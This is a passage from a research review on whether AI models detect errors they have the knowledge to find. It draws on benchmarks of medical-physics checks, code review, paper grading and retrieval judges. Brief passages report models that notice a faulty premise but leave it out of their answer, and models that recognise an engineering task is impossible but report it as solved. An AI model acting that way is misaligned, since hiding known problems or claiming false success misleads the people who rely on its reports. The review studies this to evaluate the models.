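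A defender of the fluency reading could count a claim's familiarity as part of its "surface". A model trained on accurate textbooks might assign the false sentence about Shor's algorithm a lower probability than the true one, and flag it for that reason alone. Some detections might happen this way. But if a false claim counts as less fluent because it contradicts the textbooks, then fluency includes much of what people mean by knowing the subject. The fluency reading also no longer gives a reason to expect that changing the tone or formatting should matter.

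Relying on surface features is sometimes reasonable, since a variable called `total_sum` usually does hold a total. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) treats names as useful signals that may be wrong. A checker could have the knowledge to trace a program but still rely on the names when they seem to settle the matter. Its error would then come from not using that knowledge.

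Many wrong verdicts also have causes other than style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models mark students' mathematics, took 72 solutions whose marks were badly off and rewrote each in a standard format without changing its logic. The models' marks were still badly off for 88.9% of them, far more than would be expected if untidy presentation had been the main problem.

### Whether stronger models are still swayed

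The judges in the four experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest, but neither was in the two experiments on code. Padding had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, but DeepSeek's reasoning badly misled it, so even for one model, whether wording sways the verdict depends on the kind of surface change.

Newer models have shown similar weaknesses in related tasks. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the original programs and 76% after the researchers renamed the variables. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on the originals and was less affected by the renaming. A checker that misreads a program because of its variable names will also misjudge some bugs, although predicting an output is not the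 same task as checking an answer.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in different styles without changing their scientific content. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed them. Confident wording strongly and consistently affected the reviews. Making the English sound more or less native had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

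The originals had 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions differed much more from the originals. The difference in reviews may therefore arise more because the models penalised heavy hedging than because they rewarded confidence. Hedging can also weaken a paper's claims, which a reviewer may legitimately count against it. The team planted no errors, so the experiment measured how favourably the models reviewed a paper but did not test whether confident wording makes them miss mistakes.

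Models from late 2026 still miss enough errors that style could matter. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 patches (proposed changes to a program) that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. Each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at the highest of the three effort settings tried. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues did not vary how the patches looked. Repeating the experiment with misleading comments or renamed variables would test more directly whether style sways these models.

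## Whether models miss errors on points they know

To find out whether a checker knew the point it missed, a tester has to ask about that point in another way, for example by having the checker do the calculation it has just approved. Quantum-Audit does not pair each question with another on the same point, but a recent test in medical physics does.

### Three tasks from the same numbers

Medical physicists calculate how much radiation a machine must deliver to give a patient the prescribed dose, and they check one another's work. Nusrat designed MedPhysBench to test models on both jobs. A program draws the details of a case at random, computes the right answer and makes up to three items from the same inputs:

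- a calculation, in which the model works out the answer itself
- a worksheet check, in which it reads a colleague's full working, gives a verdict and names the first wrong step
- a result check, in which it sees only the colleague's final figure

Half of the checks contain one planted error. Some errors are slips, such as a transposed digit, and others are mistakes of method, such as leaving out a correction factor. The later steps on the worksheet follow from the error, as they would in real work. A program grades the answers and accepts calculations within 0.5% to 2% of the correct value, depending on the type.

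Nusrat ran 12 models in October 2026. Ten of them answered 600 calculations and 300 checks of each kind, and the two most expensive answered half as many. In the table, *H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Calculations right | Worksheet check: *H* / *F* | Result check: *H* / *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
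| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% / 2% | 99% / 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90% / 3% | 95% / 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 95% / 42% | 92% / 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83% / 5% | 97% / 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% / 67% | 90% / 85% |
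| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% / 5% | 96% / 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69% / 61% | 95% / 71% |

Claude Fable 5.1's calculation score is misleading because a provider filter blocked 15 of its 300 responses and another 11 broke off early. It got 98.5% of the completed calculations right.

Five models caught nearly every planted error with few false alarms. However, most of the errors were large, and 55% changed the final result by more than a fifth. Nusrat calculated how well a checker would do if it did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range for that type of item. It would catch 37% of the errors and flag 5% of the correct results, giving a *J* of 0.32. Mistral Large 3 (0.05) and Gemma 3 27B (0.24) scored lower on the same result checks.

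Mistral got 85% of its own calculations right, but it rejected 85% of the correct results it was asked to check. If it had redone each calculation and compared the answers, it should have rejected correct results roughly as often as its own calculations went wrong, or about 15% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a smaller gap, with 11% of its calculations wrong and 36% of correct results rejected. The comparison is rough because the checks cover only five of the ten types of calculation, and those may be harder than average. Still, both models seem to have judged these results less accurately than they could have calculated them.

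Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. They rejected some correct results because they had miscalculated, and each time they proposed a wrong replacement.

### One omitted correction

Overall detection rates cannot show whether a model knew the point it missed. In one result check, a colleague had left out a correction for distance. Four of the ten models that saw this check failed to catch the error, including Claude Opus 5.5, which otherwise did very well. Nusrat noticed this and built a further test around the omission.

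The correction concerns where a machine's output is measured. In these cases, the patient's tumour is 100 cm from the radiation source, at the point around which the machine rotates (the isocentre). The stated output applies slightly further away, at 100 cm plus the depth *d* at which the dose peaks. Because radiation weakens with the square of the distance, the output at the isocentre is higher by a factor of

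((100 + *d*) ÷ 100)²

If *d* is 1.5 cm, the factor is about 1.03. A physicist who leaves it out will set the machine to deliver 3% too much radiation. Across the cases in the test, the excess ranged from 3.0% to 6.5%.

Nusrat made five items from each of 20 sets of inputs: the calculation, a worksheet with the correction missing, a result with the correction missing, and correct versions of the worksheet and the result. Six models answered all 100 items. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes on the calculations or on the items with the correction missing. Three of the other four models failed in different ways.

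Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out of all 20 of its own calculations and accepted 17 of the 20 wrong worksheets. In the result checks it accepted all 20 wrong figures and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the figure without the correction. Its *J* was therefore −0.95 on these result checks, compared with 0.88 on those in the main test. The model consistently applied a wrong rule, whereas carelessness alone would have given a *J* nearer 0. In five of its acceptances it stated the rule, which was that a setup of this kind needs no correction for distance. That is true of machines whose output is specified at the isocentre, but according to the items, this machine's output is not.

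Lack of knowledge explains these misses well, because the model made the same mistake whether it was calculating or checking. But the model may have had some of the knowledge, since on the 20 similar calculations in the main test it got one right at its normal setting and six right when Nusrat set it to reason at greater length.

GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that lacked it. It missed the correction in only three calculations, so at least 13 of the worksheets it accepted covered cases in which it had applied the correction itself. Ignorance cannot explain why it accepted those. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that forgot the correction as often when checking as when calculating would have accepted about three worksheets.

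The worksheets may have misled GPT-6 Luna because every number in them follows correctly from the formulas as written, so checking each line in turn would find no error. Finding it requires checking whether the formula is complete, which GPT-6 Luna evidently did when it had to choose the formula itself.

Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 calculations and named it as missing in all 20 wrong worksheets. But when it saw only the final figure, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. It also rejected 6 correct ones, and in 5 of those cases it proposed the figure without the correction. So when checking a result, the model sometimes left out a step that it had included in all of these calculations. The colleague's wrong figures cannot fully explain this, because the model also left out the correction when the colleague's figure was right. It may have calculated less carefully when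 it only had to judge a result. It had also left the correction out of one calculation in the main test, so its knowledge was not perfectly reliable there either.

The counts show that such failures happen, but not how common they are. All 20 cases are versions of a single calculation, which Nusrat chose after seeing the main results, and the three weaker models were selected for their accuracy on that calculation. Across the main test, Nusrat could only weakly test whether a model's calculation errors and checking errors fell on the same items. No medical physicist has independently reviewed the items, and nobody has measured how well human physicists would do on them. The wrong worksheets were also a step shorter than the correct ones, which might have made them easier to spot. If so, GPT-6 Luna missed errors despite that extra clue.

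### Errors of omission

The missing correction is an omission, a kind of error that models catch poorly in other tests. The models in *Critical or Compliant?* caught every contradiction and caught invented facts in 95.6% of attempts, but they caught omissions in only 28.4%. People in the same study also found omissions hardest. Unlike a contradiction, an omission leaves nothing in the text to point at, so readers can notice it only if they have the complete argument in mind.

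*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar gap. When model judges were asked whether the answer followed in worked solutions with a required step deleted, they passed 78% to 99% of the solutions, depending on the judge. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones.

But a judge may have good reason to pass a solution with a deleted step. As the paper acknowledges, the answer still follows if the reader can supply the step from the rest of the solution. The omission in Nusrat's worksheets is different because it makes the final dose wrong, so reading an abbreviated argument generously does not justify GPT-6 Luna's acceptances.

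Models sometimes notice an error but do not mention it in the final answer, so a tester who sees only that answer would count the error as missed. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object when a request for a recommendation rests on a faulty premise. Among 31,172 responses from seven models with readable reasoning, 6,625 (21%) identified the faulty premise in the reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes models that recognised in their reasoning that an engineering task was impossible, but reported it as solved.

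### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Another way to test for unused knowledge is to tell a model where the mistake is and see whether it can correct it. Tyen and colleagues did this in 2023 with their dataset BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty one. The model made these errors naturally. In one example, it has to put four words in alphabetical order and drops "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step.

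In a test by Tyen and colleagues, a checker had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9% overall, although people with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told models where the mistake was, the models' final answers improved on all five types of task. The researchers concluded that the models could correct mistakes but not find them.

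This fits the unused-knowledge reading, because a model that can redo a sorting step correctly must know how to sort. However, the error's location also reveals that the answer is wrong and which part to leave alone, and a second attempt may then succeed partly by luck.

Von Recum and colleagues repeated the mistake-finding test in February 2026 with models trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of solutions for which each model named the right step. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the "Thinking" version was trained to reason at length.

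| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 88.7 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 |

OpenAI's o3 improved on GPT-4 in every task, but the comparison slightly overstates the improvement. The GPT-4 figures match those that Tyen and colleagues obtained by showing it a whole solution and asking it to locate the error straight away. When they had GPT-4 reason about each step separately, it scored 90.7% on tracking objects, almost the same as o3. But the same method lowered its score on logical deduction to 10.3%, so GPT-4 did not reliably benefit from the extra reasoning.

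The pair of Qwen models is more informative about knowledge. On word sorting, the version without long reasoning found the right step 2.8% of the time, and the version with it 50.8%. The weaker version probably knew the alphabet but did not work through the list carefully enough to use it. The two models hardly differed on arithmetic and object tracking, so long reasoning did not help everywhere.

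### When models revise their own answers

Tyen and colleagues showed that models could correct mistakes they had failed to find. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found nearly the reverse. They asked five models 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, then showed each model its first answer and asked whether it agreed. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could evidently distinguish between the two to some extent, but their accuracy hardly changed.

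For example, suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. On a second look it changes 15% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, so it is five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. That makes 30 changes to wrong answers and 24 to right ones. If a third of the wrong answers it changes become right, it gains 10 right answers and loses 24.

Tao and colleagues then told the models which of their answers were wrong, without revealing the right ones. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B 17% each. The last three did no better than guessing, so their results give no evidence that they had known the right answers.

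The result is a useful check on the argument from repair. A model may recover after a hint because it had the relevant knowledge, or because the hint removed one wrong option. Comparing its score with guessing roughly separates these explanations. However, a score near one third does not prove that the model was guessing, since the questions it got wrong were presumably its hardest.

Crowdworkers with no special expertise did better with the same procedure, raising their average accuracy from 83% to 88%. The instruction to agree or disagree may have encouraged the models to make too many changes. In a separate task, rating film reviews, Tao and colleagues told models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then made far fewer changes, and their scores fell less. The five main models date from early 2025 or before, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same general pattern.

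### Signals of correctness inside a model

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge without questioning the model by examining its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a program. If these differ between correct and incorrect programs, the model may be detecting errors even when its verdicts do not reflect them.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested four small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the hidden states for correct and failed solutions to the same tasks and extracted the direction in which the two typically differed. On 457 practical programming tasks, they used this direction to pick the correct program out of four and succeeded 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. When they picked by the models' stated confidence instead, they succeeded 25% to 41%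 of the time, even with the better of two ways of asking each model.

The gap between stated confidence and internal signal was largest on a set of easier tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder's stated confidence picked the correct program only 7% of the time, while its internal signal picked it 61% of the time. Random choice would be right about 30% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests that the question used to get the model's confidence did not work as intended. Stated confidence may therefore be a poor measure of what these models can do when asked to check code properly.

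The signal was also usually weaker when the team extracted it from one set of tasks and applied it to another. In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) suspected that the signal reflected incidental differences, such as variable names and coding style. They made pairs of programs that differed only in a planted bug. On the practical tasks, the direction they extracted from these pairs distinguished the correct programs in them from the buggy ones very accurately, but it did not help to rank other candidate solutions, whose errors were natural.

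Part of the signal seems to reflect how hard the task is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a small Qwen model's hidden states, read after it had seen a programming task but before it had written anything, to predict whether its solution would work. The AUC, which is the chance that a measure ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. Adjusting for the length of the task description lowered it only to 0.84. Since there was no code yet, and so no bug to detect, the hidden states must have carried information about whether the model could handle the task.

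Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* with two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Internal predictors of whether a program was correct carried over from one benchmark to another, largely because they identified problems on which the model tended to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem, which is what a checker has to do.

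Campos and colleagues also tested whether hidden states could predict when a model's verdict was right. To find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, they copied parts from the model's run on one program into its run on another and checked whether the verdict changed to match. For Qwen3-Coder, a predictor based on the controlling part beat the model's own confidence by 0.11 in AUC, and by 0.09 when they moved to a different programming language. The advantage was not consistent for gpt-oss-20b or across benchmarks.

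This partly answers the objection that a model may be unable to use information that researchers can extract from it, because here the information affects the verdict. But the information is about how reliable the verdict is. A model whose hidden state shows that its verdict is unreliable may not know what is wrong with the program. Matched questions such as Nusrat's are better evidence of whether it knows that.

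### Producing without understanding

According to two well-known papers, models can produce good answers about things they do not understand. If that is true, GPT-6 Luna's correct calculations would not prove that it knew why the correction was needed.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) hypothesises that models learn to produce expert-looking work without first learning to understand it, whereas people usually need to understand a subject first. The team compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 language datasets, each with one version that required writing an answer and another that required choosing the right answer from several. On 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing them.

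GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well with both kinds of alternatives.

The hypothesis predicts that a model will be worse at judging answers than a person who writes equally good ones. The model could still find judging easier than writing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) examined whether models do, using solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and each agreed with human experts about more steps than it had originally got right. The paper takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

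That sets a low bar, however. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had got right. To score higher, it needs only to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Davidson and colleagues found a clearer advantage for checking with simple facts, but only at certain levels of exposure to the fact in training. They also point out that studies in which models produce answers better than they check them use other kinds of task, which may depend on different mechanisms.

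Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are predictable. Someone who can define a haiku clearly, for example, can normally recognise one. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand the concept. The researchers call a model's apparent understanding in such cases "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian story.

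Seven models had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the reported rates of failure in using it were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study tested no people. It also criticises the paper for doubling its error rates, and halves them all to get 20% to 28%. The doubling criticism is right for one task, recognising examples. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that rate so that random guessing would score 1, and the models' actual error rate was about 28%. But the table's note mentions scaling only for that task, so the 40% rates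 for producing and editing examples appear to be ordinary error rates.

A more serious problem is that the paper does not measure how often people make these mistakes. Its argument depends on people not making them, and it gives examples that it says no one who understood the concept would make. Some of the judgements were also debatable, such as whether posts from an online forum about overreacting showed a particular psychological bias.

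Even taken at face value, the results are only partly relevant to planted errors. Reciting a definition is easier than applying it, so a model might recite a definition correctly and then fail to apply the concept because it never learned how. GPT-6 Luna, however, had already applied the correction to the same numbers that it later failed to check. It may have applied the formula without understanding the physics, but it had everything it needed to find the error.

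Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2% or less. In another test, models wrote answers to their own questions, some correct and some deliberately made slightly wrong, and later graded them. The grades from o3-mini didn't match the intended correctness of its answers in 33% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Some of these mismatches may be planted errors that the model missed, but others may be answers that were supposed to be wrong and turned out correct.

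## Whether instructions and source material change what is found

GPT-6 Luna approved worksheets that lacked a correction it had applied in its own calculations. A tester can look for the same kind of gap without a second task by keeping the errors fixed and changing the checker's instructions or source material. An instruction such as "check each claim" contains no facts about the subject, so if it raises *J* substantially, the model's score without it did not measure knowledge alone. A gain from source material is harder to interpret because the source supplies facts.

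### Grading a whole submission or searching it for errors

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, tried both kinds of instruction on GPT-4. In a pilot, they found its answers to targeted questions much more useful than its response when asked to "write a review", though they gave no figures. They then wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. The pilot paper illustrates the kind of error, claiming that any method of searching a sorted list of *m* numbers needs at least √*m* comparisons in the worst case. Binary search needs only about log₂ *m*, which for a million numbers is about 20 comparisons, while the claim implies at least 1,000.

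GPT-4 had three attempts with each of three prompts, and a single success counted as a detection. It found the error in five papers when simply asked to check the claims, in six when the prompt also included the pilot paper and its error as an example, and in seven when it received each paper a few sentences at a time, with a question after each part. With each prompt, it also called a correct passage wrong in one paper. A difference of one paper between prompts could easily be chance.

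No prompt helped with the other six papers. They did not include a full proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 could not look for a faulty step and had to know, or work out, that the claim was false. All three prompts for the 13 papers asked about errors. The comparison with a general review comes from the pilot, although Xi and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that GPT-4 struggled with the 13 papers when asked for one.

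Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of 55 conference submissions containing 145 planted errors. A review earned credit for an error only if it gave both its location and its nature. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results.

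Each error conflicted with evidence that remained in the submission, so a careful reader could have found most of them by comparing passages. The low detection rates are therefore weak evidence about specialised knowledge. Alharbi gave the models unaltered submissions only with the ordinary request, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better checking and whether the cross-checking instruction also produced more false complaints.

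A more recent study, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), used stronger models but recorded only the marks they gave. Alexander took one good student-style project, an analysis of earthquake data, and made seven copies, each with one fault. Seven models graded every copy three times against a 26-item rubric. The table gives average marks out of 100.

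| Version of the project | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | All seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Latitude adjustment described but missing from the model | 77 | 77 | 90 |
| Wrong main finding in the headline | 82 | 87 | 92 |
| Test script that checks nothing | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Wrong data source named | 83 | 90 | 93 |
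| Causal claim for a model that estimates an association | 85 | 86 | 93 |
| Reference to a table that does not resolve | 84 | 93 | 95 |

Only the fabricated data lowered the average mark by more than five points. Six graders gave that version 0, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all eight versions 100. The grading instructions help explain the result. Graders had to check for four offences that reduce the whole mark to zero, including the use of generated data, and quote the evidence. They had no such instruction to look for the other six faults.

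The graders may have noticed those faults even though the marks dropped only slightly, because tests are worth only 4 of the rubric's 108 points and cross-references only 1. A grader who noticed the empty test script and gave no points for tests would lower the mark by less than 4 out of 100, and the average fell by 3. But one grader's three marks for the same project typically differed by almost 4 points in the main experiment, so a drop of that size could also be noise.

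The wrong headline is more worrying because a false main finding affects several parts of a paper, yet Opus 5.5 deducted no marks for it. A grader might still have noticed the mistake and judged it minor. Alexander reports the marks but not whether the graders' comments mentioned the faults, which would settle the question.

### Warned or not warned

A checker may also behave differently if it knows that something is wrong. Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, tested how a model handles faulty instructions when it has not been warned about them. Their guide gave an AI agent the equations, parameters and five stages of construction for a simulation of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. They planted one defect in each of four copies of the guide and left a fifth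 unaltered as a control.

Claude Opus 4.8 built a simulation from each copy of the guide. Its instructions were to implement the guide exactly, consult no other file, stop after each stage so that a person could look at the results, and log any discrepancy it noticed in the guide. Nobody told it that the guide might contain a planted defect. Castro and colleagues counted a detection only if, in its log, the model identified the defect as a defect, named the affected relation and proposed a correction.

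| Planted defect | Effect on the simulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The equations had no solution | Caught unaided |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The solver's equations became singular, so they did not determine a unique answer | Caught after a hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion through porous material | The simulation ran normally | Never caught |
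| Wrong units in an empirical formula | Some coefficients came out thirty times too high | Caught unaided |

The agent therefore caught two of the four defects unaided and a third with a hint. With only four cases, the 95% interval for the unaided rate is 15% to 85%, so the individual cases are more informative than the rate. One control build is also too few to give a useful false-alarm rate.

Castro and colleagues concluded that detection depended on whether the guide contained a contradiction. They had edited the explanatory text around the defects to avoid giving them away, but the reversed sign still conflicted with an equation elsewhere, and the wrong units conflicted with a constant in the formula. The missing term caused the most conspicuous failure, but nothing in the guide conflicted with the omission, and the agent needed the hint to find it. Contradictions may not fully explain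 the results, because the agent rejected the coefficients in the units case as implausibly large. That requires some sense of how large they should be, although the guide also gave expected magnitudes.

The guide left out the correction for substances diffusing more slowly through porous material than through open liquid, and the omission was consistent across its equations, examples and derived numbers. The simulation still converged and conserved charge. One result fell at the edge of its expected range, and the agent explained it away. When the agent then fitted the simulation to experimental data, changes to other parameters hid most of the error. One of those parameters ended up 41% below its value in the other builds.

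An earlier accident suggests that the agents could understand this correction. A draft of the guide had given diffusion rates both with and without it, and the two versions differed by a factor of 3.54. None of the agents that used the draft mentioned the conflict. When a researcher told an agent to compare two simulations whose results disagreed, it found the difference in the code, traced it to the two definitions in the guide and explained the physical consequences. This fits the unused-knowledge reading, but besides prompting the agent to think, the request included two versions to compare and the information that they differed.

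The instruction to implement the guide exactly may also have discouraged objections. The researchers chose the physics and the agent wrote the code, so an agent that noticed the missing correction might have assumed it was a deliberate simplification. A second set of builds with the warning "this guide may contain an error" would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

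*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* comes closer to such a comparison. Its problems come in pairs, one flawed and one sound, and three recent models each rejected 23 to 28 of the 30 flawed ones. The researchers then changed the prompt for four models from one provider, replacing the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and requiring the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones. At least part of the change therefore came from a greater readiness to object, as with the code-review prompts that raised false alarms. *Tampered ML* gives better evidence that a warning can improve checking, because its side-by-side choices rule out a greater readiness to object as the explanation.

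### With and without the source

A checker sometimes cannot find an error because it lacks the document that the answer contradicts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this effect by giving judges the same answers with and without the source documents. The answers contained natural errors that human annotators had marked.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only the answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

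The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved passages, they were scored by F1, which is high only if a judge flags most of the faulty text and little else. The team also sampled 1,100 claims from the other collection, LLM-AggreFact, where people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. This report converts the balanced accuracy on these claims to *J*.

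| Collection and score | Range without the source | Range with the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, F1 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.34–0.48 |
| LLM-AggreFact, *J* | 0.13–0.17 | 0.55–0.59 |

On both collections, the worst judge with the source scored higher than the best judge without it. On RAGTruth, Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source, while a weaker judge scored 0.336 with it. The gain in *J* shows that the source did more than make the judges more likely to object.

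Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at telling faulty sentences from correct ones in a set of news summaries when it had the article. With the article, the share of faulty sentences it flagged fell from 93% to 84%, but the share of correct sentences it flagged fell much further, from 80% to 31%, so *J* rose from 0.13 to 0.54. The detection rate alone would suggest that the article made the model slightly worse.

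Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge a passage that belonged to a different question. On RAGTruth, a small language model was used to check which of the problems the judge reported matched the marked errors.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 12.4 |
| Answer and wrong source | 76% | 20.9 |
| Answer and right source | 92% | 7.5 |

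Giving the judge the wrong source raised the detection rate by 15 points, although the source contained no relevant evidence. The judge reported more errors overall, and some of them were real. An irrelevant document is therefore a useful control, just as a "sham" rewrite is for planted errors.

Instructions and sources seem to help in different ways. In a further experiment with 166 answers, the whole increase in errors found by the language-model judge came from giving it the source. Telling the judge what counted as a defect gave the largest reduction in false complaints, about 3.6 per error-free answer. The team worked out this breakdown after seeing the results, and the prediction they had recorded beforehand failed, so the finding needs to be replicated.

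A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, but it made the judge of news summaries raise more false alarms. When the judge saw a good human-written summary as well as the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%, apparently because it counted true statements as errors if the human summary had left them out. An explanation of Shor's algorithm can also be right in many ways, so a textbook passage would probably help a checker more than a reference explanation.

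The gap is weaker evidence about specialised knowledge than its size suggests. Even an expert on building costs could not have known what the three retrieved passages said, so the judge's failure to spot that error without them shows nothing about its knowledge of construction. Kumar and colleagues showed that a test can produce a low score by withholding the evidence that defines the error. The false claim about Shor's algorithm is different because standard textbooks contradict it, and the checker may have learned the relevant fact. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a textbook passage helps with that kind of error.

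### Whether an expert should need prompting

A model that finds an error only when told to look may lack real expertise. An engineer who understands porous electrodes should notice a missing correction without a warning. Knowing which points to check is part of expertise, so a model needs less of it when the prompt supplies those points.

Human experts do not meet the standard this objection sets for models. The *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the planted errors in their own field, and there is also direct evidence from programmers. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, review about 160 lines of Java containing two planted security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

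| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% |

The second group also received a definition of a software vulnerability, but this is very unlikely to have taught anyone that MD5 is broken. So many of those in the first group who missed that flaw must have known enough to find it. Two more groups received the instruction and a security checklist, which for one group was short and tailored to the code. Neither did significantly better than the group given the instruction without a checklist. All the participants reviewed code containing both flaws, so the experiment did not measure how many extra false alarms the instruction would cause in sound code.

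Braz and colleagues then revealed the flaws and asked the participants why they had missed them. In the group without the security instruction, detection rates were low for both the password log and MD5, which were in the same code, but the main causes differed. Those who missed the password log most often said they had been concentrating on something else, while those who missed MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience.

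The comparison with people shows that someone can know a subject and still need a prompt to find an error in it, but it does not show that a particular model knows the subject. Nearly 40% of the reviewers who were looking for security problems still missed MD5, and several of them said they lacked the knowledge. A model that misses an error after a clear instruction may also lack the knowledge.

This dependence matters less in practice for models than for people, because a company can easily attach the same instruction to every piece of code that a model reviews, whereas a person's attention will lapse. But this works only if somebody knows what to ask for. A user could write "Check each formula against the physics" without knowing where the errors are, but "Check whether the diffusion rates include the porous-material correction" nearly tells the model what the error is.

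### What a fair test should report

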